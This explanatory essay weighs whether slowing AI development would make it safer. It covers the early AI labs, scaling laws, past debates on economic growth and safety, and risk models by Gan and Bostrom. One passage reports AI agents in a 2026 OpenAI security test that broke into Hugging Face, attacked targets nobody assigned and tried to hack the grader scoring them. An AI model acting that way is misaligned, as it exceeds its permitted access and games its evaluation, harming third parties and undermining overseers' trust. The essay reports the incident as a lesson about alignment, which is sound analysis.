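# Whether slower AI development would be safer, and how the early AI labs weighed it

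## What slowing AI down means, and who the early labs were

Slowing AI down, as a safety measure, means gaining time before or during the arrival of AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some people who believed that more time would make such AI safer still set out to build it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a May 2015 email to Elon Musk from Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

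Most people in the field use the term AGI, for artificial general intelligence, though they don't all define it the same way. TIME, in a 2023 profile of the researcher Shane Legg, defined it as AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". "Superintelligence" usually means AI well beyond either definition. "Powerful AI" covers all of these, and forecasters call the time until it exists a timeline.

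### What a frontier lab does

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. These models are neural networks, very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers feed the network examples, measure how far its output is from what they wanted, and run a procedure that adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this across an enormous body of data instead of writing rules for tasks such as translating a sentence or repairing a program. When it launched, OpenAI (2015) explained to the public that these networks can "twist themselves into a wide range of algorithms" depending on the data.

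Labs first train the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude to predict the next piece of text. In later stages, the lab rewards the model for giving answers that people prefer, or for finishing tasks whose results a program can check. The lab then tests and releases the model and starts on the next one, often before it has finished with the last.

All this takes arithmetic on a huge scale. Compute is the usual word for the computing power that supplies it, whether for training models, studying them or running them for customers. With more compute a lab can train a larger network on more data, and the error falls as it does so, with a regularity that surprised many researchers. They call these regularities scaling laws. In its simplest form such a law reads

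$$L = a\,C^{-b}$$

where L is the model's average error in predicting text, C is the compute that went into training, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the error by 10 to the power of −0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11 percent, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11 percent. That may look like poor value. But to predict the end of a worked sum, or the last line of a proof, a model has to get the sum or the proof right, so small reductions in average error can bring abilities that the previous model lacked.

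Better methods are the other source of progress. An improved network design, cleaner data or a more efficient training procedure achieves the same result with fewer operations. Gains in compute and methods multiply. If, in one year, a lab triples its compute and halves the compute it needs for a given result, it can train as though it had six times as much compute. A limit on chips therefore slows growth in compute but not improvement in methods.

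How much each factor matters was an open question when the labs were young. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, wrote to Musk that the field could not yet build AI because it lacked key ideas. He added that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He thought massive clusters were "very worth getting" but mattered less than the ideas. OpenAI had started with pledges of $1 billion and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in its first few years. By contrast, Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that when the rival lab Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its filing showed $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure.

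AI models have recently begun to develop some of the better methods themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

### Capabilities and alignment

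A model's capabilities are what it can do. Alignment is the separate work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Legg led DeepMind's technical safety team for AGI, which worked on alignment, trying to make sure that powerful future AI systems would behave as their creators intended and not develop harmful goals of their own.

A model can be capable without being aligned, because training rewards whatever the lab manages to measure, which is never quite what the lab wanted. An incident in July 2026 shows the difference. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer on their own) were taking part in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Amodei's account, they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were irrelevant to the task, and they tried to hack the "grader", the system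 that scored their performance. The break-in required capability, but using that capability on those targets was a failure of alignment. Amodei treats the two as separate quantities, and he worries about a group of agents that is equally misaligned but more capable.

Whether a slower pace would be safer depends on how quickly capabilities grow and how quickly alignment and other safeguards improve in the meantime.

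### Five meanings of "slower"

People who argue over slowing AI often have different things in mind. At least five need keeping apart.

- *A later start.* Nobody tries to build powerful AI yet, or those who would try agree to wait. This is the option that Altman's email dismissed. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thought it deserved at least consideration: people might try to avert the building of dangerous machines altogether, at least for as long as it remains unclear how dangerous they are.

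- *Slower growth in compute.* Development goes on, but labs buy fewer chips, or a government caps the largest training run and raises the cap by degrees. Methods still improve under the cap, so models do too. Such a limit need not touch the whole field. *How to think about slowing AI*, an essay for people who worry about misaligned AI, counts vision, robotics, medical imaging and narrow game-playing among the kinds that seem safe, and suggests that the concern may come down to large language models, some systems for biology and chemistry, and some that learn by reinforcement (by trial and reward).

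- *A delayed release.* The lab has finished a model and keeps it from the public for some months. Testers get longer with it and the outside world meets it later. Inside the lab, though, work on the next model can carry on at full speed, and staff may be using the unreleased one to help.

- *A pause at a danger point.* Here the lab works at its normal pace until tests show that a model has reached some defined level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to a person who wants to make a biological weapon. That level is a capability threshold. A promise that named safeguards must be in place before work continues past it is an if-then commitment, and a company's published set of such promises is a scaling policy. A pause in the general sense is any temporary stop to training or deploying more capable models, with or without a threshold to set it off.

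- *A longer takeoff.* Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Estimates of its length run from days to decades. Sutskever was already using the phrase "hard takeoff", for the very fast kind, in an email of January 2016. To slow AI in this sense is to stretch out that one period, whenever it begins.

A later start and a longer takeoff are the easiest pair to confuse, because either can delay the arrival of AI that is far beyond human level. The timeline below uses invented dates. H marks the year AI reaches roughly human level, and S marks the year it is far beyond that level.

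```
Year            0         5         10        15
Later start     ----------------------------H=S
Longer takeoff  ----------H===================S
```

Both lines end in year 15. With the later start, people spend fourteen years without human-level AI, then have one year with it before something far stronger arrives. With the longer takeoff, human-level AI arrives after five years, and people have ten years to live with it, study it and correct it before the stronger kind arrives. A lab can want one of these and oppose the other, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it favoured an earlier start, arguing that this would leave less of an overhang, meaning unused compute or other resources that would let capabilities jump suddenly.

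In 2026 another term, "pacing", came into use for limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. Amodei is explicit that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. That could involve slower growth in compute, longer gaps between models, or both. If it happened once AI was near human level, it would lengthen the takeoff.

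It also matters who slows down. One lab can decide on its own to hold back a model, but capping everyone's compute requires other companies to agree or governments to mandate it. A lab that slows down alone may fall behind. That risk pressures rival developers to cut precautions to stay ahead, which is known as race dynamics. The three labs below were rivals almost as soon as the second one opened.

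### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. TIME described their mission as solving intelligence by developing AGI, then using it to solve humanity's problems. In 2011 Legg gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, and he still held that estimate twelve years later. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in 2023. Hassabis ran the combined lab until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive during a restructuring that followed delayed models and several departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

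OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Sutskever came from Google to direct its research (Fortune, 2015), and Greg Brockman came from the payments company Stripe to be its chief technology officer. On the morning of the announcement, Altman wrote to Musk that he had just heard DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day. He asked whether Musk minded if he raised everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

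Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. In December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues for a new project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. His sister Daniela, who had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, became Anthropic's president. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reports that at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them. Anthropic (2021) listed GPT-3 (OpenAI's largest language model at the time), scaling laws and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* among the subjects its team had already worked on. The company is now a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial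 interests. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

OpenAI therefore descends from Google, and Anthropic from OpenAI. Amodei had worked at Google Brain before OpenAI, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike has worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, in that order. The labs also shared investors. Musk and the investor Peter Thiel put money into DeepMind before they backed OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round. These people knew one another and had often read the same arguments about the dangers of powerful AI, but they made different decisions about how fast to develop it.

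The main occasions on which they had to decide, with a few outside events that bore on them, were these:

- 2010: DeepMind's founders start building towards AGI, with the idea of slowing down near the end.
- 2015: Altman, Musk and their colleagues found OpenAI, reasoning that others will build powerful AI if they do not.
- 2018: OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to start assisting it.
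- 2019: OpenAI releases its language model GPT-2 in stages.
- Summer 2022: Anthropic finishes training the first version of Claude and does not release it until March 2023.
- December 2022: Katja Grace publishes her essay on slowing down AI.
- Early 2023: OpenAI makes its case for starting sooner so that the last stage goes more slowly.
- March 2023: An open letter calls on all labs to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months.
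- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first scaling policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).
- 2025 and 2026: New models reach the thresholds in these policies, and the labs have to act on what they promised.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for the industry to pace the frontier.

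## Why extra time might make powerful AI safer

The case for a slower pace comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Powerful AI will be safe only if its developers know things that nobody knows yet, such as how to give a system the goals they intend and how to check that it has them.
2. Finding those things out takes calendar time, and extra money and staff can only partly replace it.
3. Slowing capabilities gives safety research more time than it costs that research in other ways.

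Slower progress in AI capabilities makes it more likely that people will know how to make powerful AI safe by the time it arrives. Developers would still have to use that knowledge, and a lab in a race might not.

The third premise, that a slowdown has to slow capabilities more than safety work, is easy to overlook. Suppose, with invented figures, that safety researchers need 12 units of knowledge, gather one unit a year, and have ten years before powerful AI arrives. They will be two units short. If a slowdown gives them fifteen years and they still gather one unit a year, they will have three more than they need. But if the slowdown also cuts their pace to two thirds of a unit a year, they will again have only ten units, and the delay will not have helped.

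Amodei used this argument in 2026 when he called for pacing, but people had fought over its premises long before.

### Research that has to happen in order

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that worked on the theory of safe AI, asked whether a world whose economy grew 1 percent a year would be more likely to get FAI than one that grew 4 percent. FAI stands for friendly AI, his name for powerful AI that turns out well for people. Yudkowsky had grown up assuming that economic growth was good, and he still thought so as a first approximation. But growth also pays for AI research, and he thought most of that research was leading towards unfriendly AI.

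He expected the work on Friendly AI to be serial, because it would need a theory of how a system can keep its goals while it rewrites itself, and each idea in such a theory builds on the one before. Unfriendly AI would not need this theory. People could cobble it together from many separate pieces, so a large field could share the labour, and computing power could make up for some of the ideas they lacked.

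In a hypothetical example, a theory of safe goals requires four discoveries that must be made one after another, and each takes five years. The theory therefore takes 20 years, whether ten people work on it or a thousand. Capability work takes 10,000 person-years, but it can be divided among any number of researchers. With 400 researchers it takes 25 years, so the theory is ready five years before the capability work is done. In a richer world that can pay for 800 researchers, the capability work takes 12.5 years, and the theorists are only halfway through their third discovery when it finishes.

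Yudkowsky argued that a richer world would spend more on AI in general as well as on safety, and that the extra money would do more for work that is easy to divide among many people. He wished the default date for unfriendly AI were 2055 instead of 2035. But he wasn't suggesting that anyone sabotage the economy. He expected deliberate attempts to slow growth to have very small effects, and he thought many of them were risky. He was asking whether a conscientious person should take or pass up a chance to increase economic growth.

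In a comment on the post, the cryptographer Wei Dai reached a similar conclusion with an argument that doesn't depend on serial work. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and each year the world puts 10 units into unfriendly AI and 1 into friendly AI. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If growth raises both efforts by 5 percent a year, it arrives after about 35 years. Safety researchers complete 100 units in either case, a twentieth of what they need, because the ratio between the two efforts never changes. But growth shortens the period in which something might change that ratio. Dai doubted that growth would make such a change likely enough, per year, to make up for the lost years. Yudkowsky added that the movement of people worried about these risks was growing faster than the economy, so extra years would favour it.

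### Grace, Christiano and the coffee lids

Katja Grace, who wrote her essay on slowing AI nine years later, granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that he had the effect of economic growth backwards. Unless the population grows too, a richer economy means that each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do, in sequence, work that would have passed through several people, each starting out ignorant. Her examples were robotic cars and more efficient coffee lids, which save researchers the hours they would have spent on traffic and lids. If safety needs a few people working for a long time, growth provides that. She suspected that growth seems to leave less time only to people who imagine everyone else speeding up and forget that they would speed up too.

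Grace's reply to the claim about serial work is good as long as growth speeds up the slow part of that work. A shorter commute, for example, may not help a researcher have ideas any faster. Grace mentioned this possibility but thought it was not obviously true. Her reply also doesn't address the point about brute computing power, which growth makes cheaper for everyone and which, in Yudkowsky's view, helps unfriendly AI more than friendly AI.

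Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that too many things had to be true at once. He listed five:

- The most important influence on future welfare is whether friendly or unfriendly AI arrives.
- This will happen quite soon, and the relevant work is already under way.
- Which kind arrives depends mainly on whether somebody has a theory of stable goals in time.
- The main difficulty in building that theory, compared with building unfriendly AI, is that the work is serial.
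- An extra 1 percent of economic activity this year noticeably changes how far AI researchers work in parallel.

Christiano didn't see how anyone could give any of these five better than an even chance, and he put the chance of all five holding at less than 1 percent. (Five independent even chances multiply to about 3 percent, so he must have thought some were less likely than even.) If all five held, he expected the harm to be small compared with the ordinary benefits of growth. Growth speeds up the things people are trying to do, such as educating children and governing well. It speeds up wars less, so a faster-growing world should fight fewer of them before reaching any given technology.

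Yudkowsky answered that Christiano had committed an "unpacking fallacy". Anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes, and he said he could do the same to the moon landing. He thought the claim about timing was irrelevant, since even 80 years would not reassure him. He gave the first claim odds of 5 to 1 or 10 to 1 in favor. He treated the two about theory as one claim, at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, and gave the last 10 to 1 or better. Multiplied together, these odds gave the argument a probability of between a half and two thirds. Neither man had new evidence, and much of the gap between Christiano's estimate of less than 1 percent and Yudkowsky's of better than even came from how each had divided the argument.

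Yudkowsky asked Christiano for one concrete example of growth helping. Christiano described a person who must decide whether to run an AI or wait, and who rightly waits in a better educated world. Yudkowsky replied that faster growth only makes that decision come sooner, after less serial thought. They did not settle the matter, but Yudkowsky confirmed to another reader that the debate had made him doubt a conclusion he had found obvious.

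All three were arguing about slowing everything. A limit on AI alone is easier to defend, because schools, diplomacy and everyday products can keep improving at their usual rate. Most of Christiano's case for growth then no longer applies, and neither does his doubt about the effect of 1 percent more economic activity. The premise about calendar time is still open to dispute.

The question has since come up again in a form close to Grace's, because a lab can run many copies of an AI model at once. If the copies do good safety research, they might fit years of work into months. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, a 2026 essay, is sceptical of plans to speed up the particular abilities that safety research needs, such as reasoning about messy concepts. Its author thinks that the same weaknesses hold back AI research in general, so fixing them would bring powerful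 AI sooner and leave less time for everyone whose work depends on time. One commenter objected that better AI researchers would also increase the total amount of safety work done before the point of no return. The author conceded that AI labour could make up for much of the lost time, though not in the work the author found most exciting. Having the AI models of six months later would help a lab a great deal but would do little for people trying to get bills through Congress.

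A lab that hands safety research to its models also has to know that those models are aligned, and the author expected this to limit the work more than the models' skill would. One critic in the discussion disagreed, pointing out that Claude Opus 5.5 was already much more helpful for experimental alignment work than Opus 4.1. The critic expected models to keep getting more helpful while staying about as aligned as they were. Calendar time may therefore matter less for experiments than it did in 2013, but it still matters for laws, institutions, and anything that people must verify themselves.

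### Getting the order right

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had already proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people worried about dangerous technologies could try to change the order in which technologies arrive, as well as the overall speed of development. He called this differential technological development, which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. With nanotechnology, for instance, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack.

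For AI, the aim is to have a way to align powerful systems before anyone can build them. If powerful AI is due in year 10 and the alignment method in year 12, people can delay the AI to year 13, or they can bring the method forward to year 9 without delaying anything. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's principle and oppose every kind of slowdown. But it is hard to distinguish work that advances alignment from work that brings powerful AI closer, and the contributors to the 2026 discussion could not agree on how to do it.

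*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers whether AI should come before or after other dangerous inventions, such as synthetic biology, nanotechnology and autonomous weapons. An aligned superintelligence would probably help humanity survive those, which is a reason to develop it first. But rushing leaves less time to align it, which could cancel the benefit or increase the total risk. If only AI is delayed, people face the other inventions without its help. In theory, Bostrom's principle avoids both problems by holding back all the risky technologies together while alignment research continues. In practice, that requires control over biology and weapons as well as AI labs.

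### Danger per month and danger per advance

The effect of a delay on safety depends partly on whether a danger is a state risk or a step risk, a distinction that EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People face a state risk for as long as they remain in some condition. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and spreading the move over more years does not generally make the risk larger or smaller.

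Delay always adds to state risk, but it can raise or lower step risk, depending on what people do with the time. Bostrom thought the state risk of the present, before powerful AI, was low compared with the step risk of creating it. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book, gives this as a big reason he thought faster computer hardware was probably bad for the world. More hardware would bring AI sooner and let people build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it worked.

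The guide also reports an objection. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars and have seen no sign that anyone has colonised space, so something must nearly always prevent this. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway AI, since an AI spreading across the galaxy would be as visible as its makers would have been. It would have to be some other danger, perhaps one that comes before AI, and the present would then be less safe than Bostrom supposed. The evidence for this conclusion is thin, because the obstacle may equally well have been the origin of life, which humanity is already past.

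Economists have found another reason why going slowly can add danger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes growth models in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. As people get richer, they care more about staying alive and put more of their effort into safety. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's version, a larger economy carries more risk in any one year, yet faster growth can lower total risk because people spend fewer years in the dangerous period before they are rich enough to put serious effort into safety. The argument for slowing AI depends on safety coming mostly from time, rather than from wealth as it does in this model.

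Both kinds of risk apply to AI once a dangerous model exists. A lab that keeps such a model running incurs state risk every month, because the model has more chances to act against its developers. Training a stronger model carries step risk, because nobody yet knows what properties it will have. If the lab takes twice as long over the same series of models, it runs each one for twice as long and still takes every step. Going slower therefore increases the total risk unless someone uses the extra time to make the models safer.

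### Gan's model of a lab that can slow down

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turns this into equations. The paper models a frontier lab during takeoff, from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The lab divides its compute, K, among capability research, safety research and serving paying customers, and K doubles every six months whatever the lab does.

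Capability rises at the rate

$$\dot{F} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

where x is the share of compute in capability research and φ(F) is the boost that the current model gives to that research. Gan sets ε at one half, so four times the research compute doubles the speed. Research at the end of takeoff is ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute.

Safety knowledge, S, accumulates at the rate

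$$\dot{S} = \sigma(F)\,y(s)$$

Here s is the share of compute used for safety research, and y(s) is a multiplier that rises with s, with diminishing returns. Raising the share from its usual 5 percent to 100 percent makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. The yield, σ, is how much protection a month of research provides at the usual share. Gan treats the overall level of σ, the productivity of safety research, as unknown.

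The danger at any moment is

$$\lambda = \left[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\,\right]e^{-S}$$

The hazard λ is the monthly rate of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The state risk, h(F), is the risk of having a model of capability F, and the step risk is k(F) times the speed of advance. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both by the same factor, and each increase of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) in S halves them. Adding up λ over all the months gives the total hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

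Suppose a lab spends ten months at a state hazard of 0.01 a month and takes steps with a total hazard of 0.2. H is 0.3, so the probability of catastrophe is 26 percent. If the lab only slows down, spreading the same steps over twenty months, the state part doubles to 0.2, the step part stays at 0.2, and the probability rises to 33 percent. If the slower lab also has enough safety knowledge throughout to halve both parts, H falls to 0.2 and the probability to 18 percent, lower than at the faster pace.

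Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the hazard and a limit on delay. In this scenario, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or nearly a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in any month spent at the ceiling. The limit on delay is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a rival might otherwise overtake the lab. Full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, so the lab has at most 30 months.

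The arithmetic starts from the last model. Without any safety knowledge its state hazard would be 2.82 a month, a rate at which catastrophe comes after about eleven days on average. That is 57 times the ceiling. To get from 57 to 1 by halving takes about 5.8 halvings, since

$$\frac{\ln 57}{\ln 2} \approx 5.8$$

If the lab puts every chip into safety research, S grows by about 0.236 a month and each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole job takes at least 17.2 months. No ordering of pauses and sprints can make it shorter, because the lab must have the knowledge before it builds the last model.

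The minimum of 17.2 months fits within the 30 months, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than Gan's central figure. At 57% of that figure, the minimum reaches 30 months and the lab has no compute left to develop anything. Below 57%, no rule can satisfy both promises.

Gan then finds a rule that does work. For twelve months, all of the lab's compute goes to safety research and capability does not advance. The lab then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Its compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so the capability research that would have taken 50 percent of the chips now takes 12.5 percent, and the other 87.5 percent can still go to safety research. The lab keeps both promises under this rule if productivity is at least 0.69 of the central figure. The threshold is above 0.57 mainly because the last step adds a hazard as large as the last model's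 state hazard, and the lab needs one more halving to cover it.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Customers' loss over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Central figure | 75% | None |
| A year of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 of central figure | 8% | 13% |
| The same | Central figure | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest learn-then-replay policy that keeps both promises | Central figure | 8% | 4.1% |

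Customers lose value because they get less compute and because better models reach them later. (Gan does not count the lives that faster progress might save.) The five-year losses look mild only because normal service resumes after month 30. Under the strictest policy, customers get nothing until then, so they lose all of the first two years' value. They lose least under the policy in which the lab learns for seven and a half months and then shares its compute more evenly, but even then they lose about half of that two-year value. A company with shareholders would probably not choose either policy unless its rivals had to do the same.

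The ceiling alone guarantees much less safety than these results suggest. A lab whose hazard stayed at the 0.0492 ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77 percent risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The learn-then-replay rule does better because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of the period and reaches it only at the end.

The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. In Gan's scenario, an extra month for safety is worth most at the start, when the current model is fairly harmless and nearly all the danger is still to come. By month 16 of a full-speed takeoff, a pause with safety research at its usual share adds more risk than it removes. OpenAI claimed in 2023 that later time is worth more, and Gan's model allows for that under certain conditions. The best moment for a year's pause moves to month 9 if safety research triples in productivity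 as models improve and half of what researchers learn from the first model no longer applies to the last. Either change alone hardly moves it.

### Which numbers are judgements

Gan acknowledges that the figures of 75 percent and 8 percent follow from assumptions. Most of the important ones come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes rules for reducing existential risk. The 18 months of takeoff, the 75 percent risk at full speed, the 12 months before a rival catches up and the three frontier companies are all the group's judgements. It also judged that the 75 percent risk would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors measured each company's risk and the government capped it.

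Gan also chose some values for illustration, such as the ten-fold speed-up of research and the split of compute at full speed (50 percent to capabilities, 5 to safety, 45 to customers). Other forecasters would start from a much lower risk, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk doesn't change the bounds of 0.57 and 0.69, because Gan sets the ceiling so that a lab using it takes exactly a year of delay, and the ceiling therefore falls with the hazard.

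Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so Gan derived the central figure from the forecasters' 40 percent. Gan treats their system of assessors and caps as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual share. For that pause to lower the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent, each month of research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twelve such months multiply the full-speed total hazard of 1.386 by 0.356, which leaves 0.493. The danger of waiting adds 0.018, and the resulting total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 percent risk.

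The belief that time helps is an input to the model, so the results aren't evidence for it. They do show how strongly the necessary delay depends on that assumption. At half the central productivity, a lab that slowed just enough to stay under the ceiling would fall 25 months behind its full-speed schedule, and at a quarter it would fall 52 months behind, more than four times the delay the deadline allows.

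If safety research achieves nothing, some ways of slowing down are harmful. Gan tried a rule that holds capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, gives safety research 25 percent and leaves the rest for customers. Takeoff then lasts 30 months instead of 18, and if safety research is useless, the risk of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, all of it state risk. Under the same assumption, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, but only because compute accumulates during the pause and the lab then moves quickly through the most dangerous levels. That reduction depends on step risk growing no faster than speed. If sudden jumps are more dangerous than that, which is the usual worry about an overhang, the pause could increase the risk instead.

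The model also assumes that the lab obeys the rule, that compute keeps growing regardless, and that the danger ends when takeoff does. Even a regulator who accepted these large assumptions would need evidence that safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan's central figure before promising to meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't settle whether any rule could meet both. To get that evidence, the regulator would need to measure how much a given piece of safety research lowers the hazard and how much of it still works on the next model.

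## The case against slowing: lost benefits and rivals who do not wait

Developers who argued against slowing down mostly gave two reasons. The first was that if powerful AI can cure diseases and end poverty, people will die in each year of delay whom it could have saved. The second was that a developer who slows down may only let a less careful rival take the lead.

### What delay costs if every future life counts

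Bostrom put a figure on the cost of delay seven years before DeepMind opened. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he supposed that an advanced civilisation could spread across the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, and estimated how many people could live there. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars. Computers built around one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. The number of simulated people who could live at one time is therefore

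$$\frac{10^{13}\times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

If a lifetime is taken to be a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer per second. Bostrom also estimated the loss for biological humans only, at 10^10 per star, and it still came to more than ten trillion lives per second.

Bostrom spelled out how this could be an argument for building everything as fast as possible, but he concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can cause last for years or decades. If the future is a billion years long, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of it. Raising the chance of having a future at all by one percentage point gains at least as much. By the same arithmetic, a delay of a century is worth accepting if it raises the chance of survival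 by one in ten million.

His conclusion depends on counting people who don't exist yet. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, only people alive now matter. Bostrom noticed in 2003 that this view changes the conclusion. People alive today lose from extinction, but they also lose if they die of old age before the benefits arrive, so they have to balance the two dangers.

### What it costs people alive today

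He worked out that balance more than twenty years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once raises average life expectancy whenever

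$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

and that holds for any x below about 97 percent. The 1,400 years do most of the work here. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

Launching now or never are not the only choices, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ before launch (1/40, or 0.025) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1400, or 0.0007). The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

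$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}$$

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. The fraction is then 1.074, its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by r gives a wait of 0.67 years, or eight months. By then the risk has fallen only to 18.6 percent. The wait is short because the gains and losses from waiting nearly cancel. Waiting a year would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5 percent of people would die of other causes in that time. An immediate launch would have given them a four-in-five chance of a long life, so the expected loss is long lives for about 2 percent of people.

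The waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* differ a great deal with the starting risk and the speed of safety research:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

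The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate speed. Waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and if it is very fast, the research is soon done.

However, the death rate in this calculation is too high for short waits. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the world's population, but his model has 2.5 percent dying each year. He chose a constant rate that matches 40 years of remaining life, while real death rates start low and climb as people age. With 0.8 percent in the formula, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years. The answer for people now alive is somewhat lower because their death rate will rise as they age, but it is still measured in years.

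Someone who counts future people would wait far longer on the same figures. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. With a billion years at stake and nothing else threatening humanity, the best wait is about 160 years. If other dangers carry a one in a thousand chance of extinction every year, and a successful launch would end them, the best wait drops to about 29 years. People who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree by decades over how long to wait, because they differ on whether to count future people or on how large the other dangers are.

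### When a short late delay is best

Bostrom expects safety research to advance quickly once AGI exists, then soon slow down. Before then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can probe it, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. In his illustration, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, and much more slowly after that.

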